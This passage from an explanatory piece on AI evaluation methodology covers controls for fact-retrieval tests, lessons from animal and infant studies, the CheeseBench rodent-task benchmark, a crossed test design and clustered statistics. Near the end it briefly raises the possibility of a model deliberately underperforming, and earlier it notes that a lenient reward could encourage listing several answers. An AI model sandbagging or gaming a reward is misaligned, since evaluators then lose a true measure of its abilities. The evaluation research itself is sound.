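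Reinforcement learning raised the test score from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 correct answers. Fine-tuning on the same training questions and their answers produced only two. Training repeatedly on the model's own latest correct replies, without penalising the wrong ones, produced 20, while a single round using the original model's correct replies produced five. The benefit therefore seems to come from repeatedly generating new replies and training on the results.

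If Qwen had never seen the training facts, every reply that earned a reward was a guess, so the training may have improved its guessing as well as its recall. The reward also gave full marks if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which could encourage the model to list several candidates. The starting score was 0% only because the researchers had selected questions that the model failed. A fact that the model recalls one time in five would pass that selection about half the time, and the model might then get it right on the next run without any training. Models trained with the weaker methods got few of the same questions right, so this selection effect probably accounts for only a small part of the 21. A fourth run of the untrained model would measure the effect directly.

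## How can one evaluation combine these controls?

Most controls exclude one explanation for a score and leave the others open. For example, multiple-choice questions about facts a model has never encountered show how often it guesses correctly, but not whether it could recall the answers to other questions without being shown the options. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species learn and think, face the same difficulty with animals. Several have written advice for people who test AI.

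### Advice from studies of animals and infants

Voudouris and colleagues warn against crediting a system with too little or too much. The dogs that followed a container instead of the hidden reward are an example of the first mistake, and Clever Hans is an example of the second. Hans was a German horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her talk at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

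Under Mitchell's six principles, researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations, vary the test items, ask how a system produces its answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors. Her group asked reasoning models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When the models' grids were right, their stated rules were the intended ones about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, which a test that counted only correct grids would have missed.

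One of Mitchell's examples shows why it helps to vary two things independently. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden shape trying to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants then reached for the helper. But the climber also bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene, and it never bounced in the hindering scene. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues put the bounce in the helping scene, the hindering scene or both. The infants tended to choose the puppet from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, they split evenly. Hamlin disputed this with new experiments, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

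*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) applied methods from animal research to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It tested transitive inference, which means concluding that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. The table gives accuracy from the paper's review draft.

| Items to compare | How the model learned their order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, in their true order of size | Statements in the prompt | 97% |
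| Random strings of characters | Statements in the prompt | 92% |
| Animals, in reverse order of size | Statements in the prompt | 78% |
| Unrelated words | Trial and error | 40% |

GPT-4o could have answered the first kind of question from its weights, without using the prompt. It could not have done this with the random strings, so the 92% is better evidence of inference. In the last test, the model chose between two words and was then told whether it was right. It mastered the training pairs within three to five trials each, but performed at about chance on new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences. However, the last test both removed the word "bigger" and replaced statements with trial and error. Stating the order of the unrelated words in the prompt would help show which change caused the drop.

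Millière and Rathkopf's revised 2026 paper describes three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. A test may demand an unrelated skill, such as replying "1" or "2" to say which sentence is grammatical. A test may also allow too little computation. In the paper's demonstration, a model that can repeat its internal processing had to say what was too big for some mason jars. It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. The third obstacle is that one process inside a model may interfere with another. Small networks trained on a type of addition can learn a general method but keep making errors for a while because memorised answers interfere with it.

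The revised paper also defines competence by what a system can do under "fair testing conditions" instead of ideal ones. These conditions remove obstacles without letting the system succeed by luck, for example because the right answers are common words. This is an improvement, but an evaluator still has to decide which conditions are fair.

### Can the distinction excuse any failure?

If an evaluator can blame every failure on some obstacle, no failure will count against the claim that a model has a competence. Some linguists reject the distinction between competence and performance for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) quotes Katzir's view that when such models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière notes that psychologists can trace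 many human failures to temporary causes and control for them in experiments. He accepts that a poor test can underestimate a model, but does not equate this with the linguists' distinction.

Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence could lie in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in its answers to prompts. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure is compatible with competence only when another explanation is more plausible than a lack of competence. That standard is sensible, but people will disagree about which explanation is more plausible, so applying it requires a test.

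A dispute about letter puzzles shows what such a test might look like. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse on puzzles such as "abc becomes abd, so what does pqrs become?" when the puzzle used a rearranged alphabet. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program. An evaluation can test this explanation by letting a model run a program to count. If counting was the obstacle, the model should recover most of the lost accuracy.

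Retrieval tests allow a stricter check, because an evaluator can include facts that the model was never trained on. If a new format removes a real obstacle to retrieval, it should raise scores on trained facts more than on untrained ones. If both rise equally, better guessing alone could explain the gain. Before looking at the results, the evaluator should also list the obstacles to be tested. Any obstacle proposed afterwards should be tested on new facts.

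### Rodent tasks for language models

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine laboratory tasks for rodents into text games. The tasks include mazes, a box with levers, and a chamber where the animal has to move to avoid a shock. The model sees a map drawn in text characters and can go forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. The same prompt for every task tells the model to earn as much reward as possible and gives general strategy advice, but doesn't explain each task's goal or rules. The only feedback is a numerical reward and the changing map. By default, the model sees its last five observations and actions, along with up to 500 characters of its own notes.

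| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rodents (estimated from published studies) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open model | 68.0% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

The comparison with rodents is loose. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from learning curves, and they describe animals after several training sessions. The models' scores use the best of three ways of drawing each maze, so luck also raises them. Each of the leading models had about ten trials per task and drawing, so an agent that succeeded half the time with every drawing would score about 63% on average. Using only the standard overhead map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could put Opus 4.7 above or below the rodents.

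Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 20% and 57% as the interface changed. It did best when it was given only its latest observation and its notes, and worst when it had to choose 16 actions at a time. Bugaud therefore treats the results as describing the model and interface together. Some of the variation is noise, since four runs that appear to have used the same default settings scored between 31.1% and 46.7%.

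CheeseBench doesn't separate memory from learning the task. In its radial maze, four of eight arms contain a reward, and the agent has to collect all four without going back to an arm it has already visited. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time with its best drawing, while the best open model managed 10%. Bugaud interprets the low scores as difficulty in keeping track of visited arms. But an agent that never works out what earns a reward will also fail, and so will one that can't steer. GPT-4.1 scored 0% and mostly chose to stay put, so its score says little about its memory. Two extra pieces of information would separate these explanations:

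| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own notes only | Original test | Memory and steering |
| List of visited arms supplied | Learning the task and steering | Steering alone |

If the model succeeds when given only the rule, it had failed to discover the task. If it succeeds when given only the list, it had failed to keep track of the arms. If it needs both, it had failed at both. CheeseBench also never lets the agent explore for several trials before rewards appear, so it can't show latent learning as Blodgett's experiment did.

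### Building the crossed test

Suppose an evaluator can add text to a model's training data and wants to know how many of the added facts the model can later use. The evaluator can use a crossed design, which includes every combination of its conditions. The design below applies the four rules from the animal experiments, including the unexposed control, to invented facts.

1. **Match the facts.** The evaluator writes 400 facts in 200 pairs, such as the birth cities of two invented chemists. A coin toss decides which fact of each pair goes into the training text, in several wordings and in both orders. The other chemist also appears there, but without her birth city, and that city appears as somebody else's birthplace. The model then meets both names and both cities, so familiarity with a name can't explain a difference in scores.

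2. **Ask about every fact in every format.** The formats might be an open question, the same question with four options, and an open question after a short biography that leaves out the answer. The score on unseen facts shows how much each format helps the model guess.

3. **Combine every format with every scoring rule.** The prompt tells the model that an error costs nothing, one point or three points. Every prompt also offers "I don't know" in the same words, because Moon found that naming a way to decline affected his models far more than the size of the penalty.

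4. **Repeat each question.** The model answers each fact four times in each condition, with new wording each time and the right option in a different position. This gives 400 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 14,400 replies.

5. **Give no feedback.** Each question starts a new conversation, without search or any memory of earlier conversations, and the weights stay fixed.

6. **Fix the conditions in advance.** The evaluator chooses the wordings, the scorer, the treatment of unreadable replies and the main comparison before collecting any replies. A separate set of facts serves for trying out prompts. Three formats, three rules and two kinds of fact produce 18 average scores, and anyone who searches 18 scores for a striking difference will probably find one by chance.

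The evaluator should record whether each reply is right, wrong, declined or unreadable, and can then recalculate the scores under a different scoring rule. The evaluator should still tell the model which rule applies, since it may answer differently when told about a penalty.

*Position* recommends testing each animal under both conditions where possible. A dog might hear one tone that comes with food and another that doesn't, so differences between dogs can't explain the result. The design above likewise tests the same model on both seen and unseen facts. The evaluator can also test each fact under both conditions by training a second copy of the model with the two halves exchanged. Every fact is then seen by one copy and unseen by the other, so a coin toss that put more of the easy facts in one half can't explain the result.

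### Two readings of one result

Suppose the test produces these scores when errors cost nothing:

| Format | Seen facts | Unseen facts | Difference | (A − g)/(1 − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 28% | 42 points | 58% |
| Open answer | 45% | 3% | 42 points | 43% |

A main effect is the effect of one condition, averaged over the others. Seen facts average 57.5% over the two formats and unseen facts 15.5%, so the main effect of exposure is 42 points. Multiple choice averages 49% and open answers 24%, so the main effect of format is 25 points. Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Exposure adds 42 points in both formats, so exposure and format do not interact when the effect is measured in percentage points.

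The last column gives the accounting formula's estimate of the share of seen facts that the model retrieved and expressed, which is 15 points higher with options. This suggests that the options helped the model use more facts, whereas the other calculation suggests that the format made no difference to what it could use.

Subtraction relies on fewer assumptions. Because a coin toss decided which facts the model saw, 42 points is a fair estimate of how much exposure raised the score, however the model guesses. The share of facts the model retrieved may be higher, because lucky guesses would have earned credit for some of them anyway. With options, the model guessed 28% of the unseen facts correctly, so exposure could improve the result on only the other 72%, and 42 is 58% of 72. With open answers, exposure could improve the result on 97%, and 42 is 43% of 97.

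The correction assumes that the model guesses as well on the seen facts it can't retrieve as on the unseen facts. This may be false, because a model that half remembers a chemist's biography may rule out some of the wrong cities. If it guessed right on 47% of the seen facts it couldn't retrieve, the share it retrieved with options would be (0.70 − 0.47)/0.53, or 43%, the same as for open answers. The options would then have improved its guesses without helping it retrieve any more facts.

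The four repetitions help decide between these explanations. If the model guessed independently with a 28% chance of success each time, it would be right exactly twice in four tries for 24% of facts. If it always gets the retrieved facts right and guesses at the other 42%, it should be right exactly twice for only about 10% of seen facts. A much higher figure would suggest that the model has partial knowledge of many facts. The pattern for the unseen facts is a better guide than the 24%, because real guesses are not independent and some cities are easier to guess than others.

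The scoring rule can interact with exposure too. Suppose a three-point penalty lowers the open-answer scores to 20% on seen facts and 0% on unseen ones. The effect of exposure has fallen from 42 points to 20, although the weights are the same. If the model now mostly replies "I don't know" where it used to answer correctly, it has become more cautious but still stores the facts. This design alone does not rule out that a model may also be underperforming deliberately.

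### Errors that cluster by fact

The evaluator has 14,400 replies but only 400 facts. Replies about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, so four of them contain less information than replies about four different facts. If *n* facts have *m* replies each, and ρ is the correlation between two replies about the same fact, the number of independent replies that would give the same precision is about

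nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 45% score on seen facts with open answers comes from 200 facts with four replies each. If ρ is 0.7, those 800 replies are equivalent to about 258 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error of 3.4 points instead of the correct 6.1. Collecting more replies per fact hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 200/0.7, or about 286, independent replies, so writing more facts is a much better use of effort.

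The simplest solution is to average the replies for each fact in each condition and calculate the uncertainty from the spread of those averages. To compare two formats, the evaluator should first take the difference between them for each fact, since a hard fact is likely to be hard in both. If several facts concern the same invented person, the person is a better unit of analysis than the fact, because a model that confuses two people may get everything about both wrong.

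Interactions are harder to measure than main effects because they compare two differences, each with its own error. With the same value of ρ throughout, each 42-point effect is uncertain by 6 to 8 points, and the difference between them is uncertain by up to about 10 points. So although the two effects in the invented result are equal, there could still be a real interaction of several points.

All these margins measure only the uncertainty from the choice of facts. A developer would need to train the model again from different random starts to measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

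### When the training data are unknown

Most evaluators can't inspect a commercial model's training text or add facts to it. They can, however, compare the model's answers about facts published before its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, with its answers about facts that became public later. The later facts are new to the model if it can't search the web and the developer hasn't added newer text during post-training. The earlier facts were presumably in the training text, but a wrong answer may mean that the fact was missing from it.

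The evaluator can't randomly assign facts to be new or old, so they have to match the two sets by topic, type of answer and fame. Matching can still fail. New facts often involve people and companies absent from the model's training data, which makes their answers harder to guess. Other new facts are easy to predict, such as the host of a sports event announced years ahead. Even well-known recent facts have had less time to appear on many web pages. The model may also decline to answer questions that contain a recent date, which lowers the score on new facts for a reason unrelated to guessing. The evaluator can leave out dates where possible and compare the sets with the model instructed to answer every question.

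These problems can bias the result in either direction. If a model scores 70% on earlier facts and could guess 28% of them, the formula gives 58%. But if the later facts are harder to guess and the model gets only 15% of them right, the formula gives 65%, so the evaluator overestimates what the model can use.

An older model can help check whether the two sets of facts are equally easy to guess. Suppose its cutoff comes before both sets, so it has seen neither. If it scores 30% on the earlier set and 22% on the later one, the earlier facts are about 8 points easier to guess. Adding those 8 points to the newer model's 15% raises the guessing rate to 23% and lowers the estimate from 65% to 61%. This assumes that the same facts are easy to guess for both models. A newer model with more background knowledge may gain more from the easier set, so the evaluator should report both estimates and,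 if possible, repeat the check with several older models.
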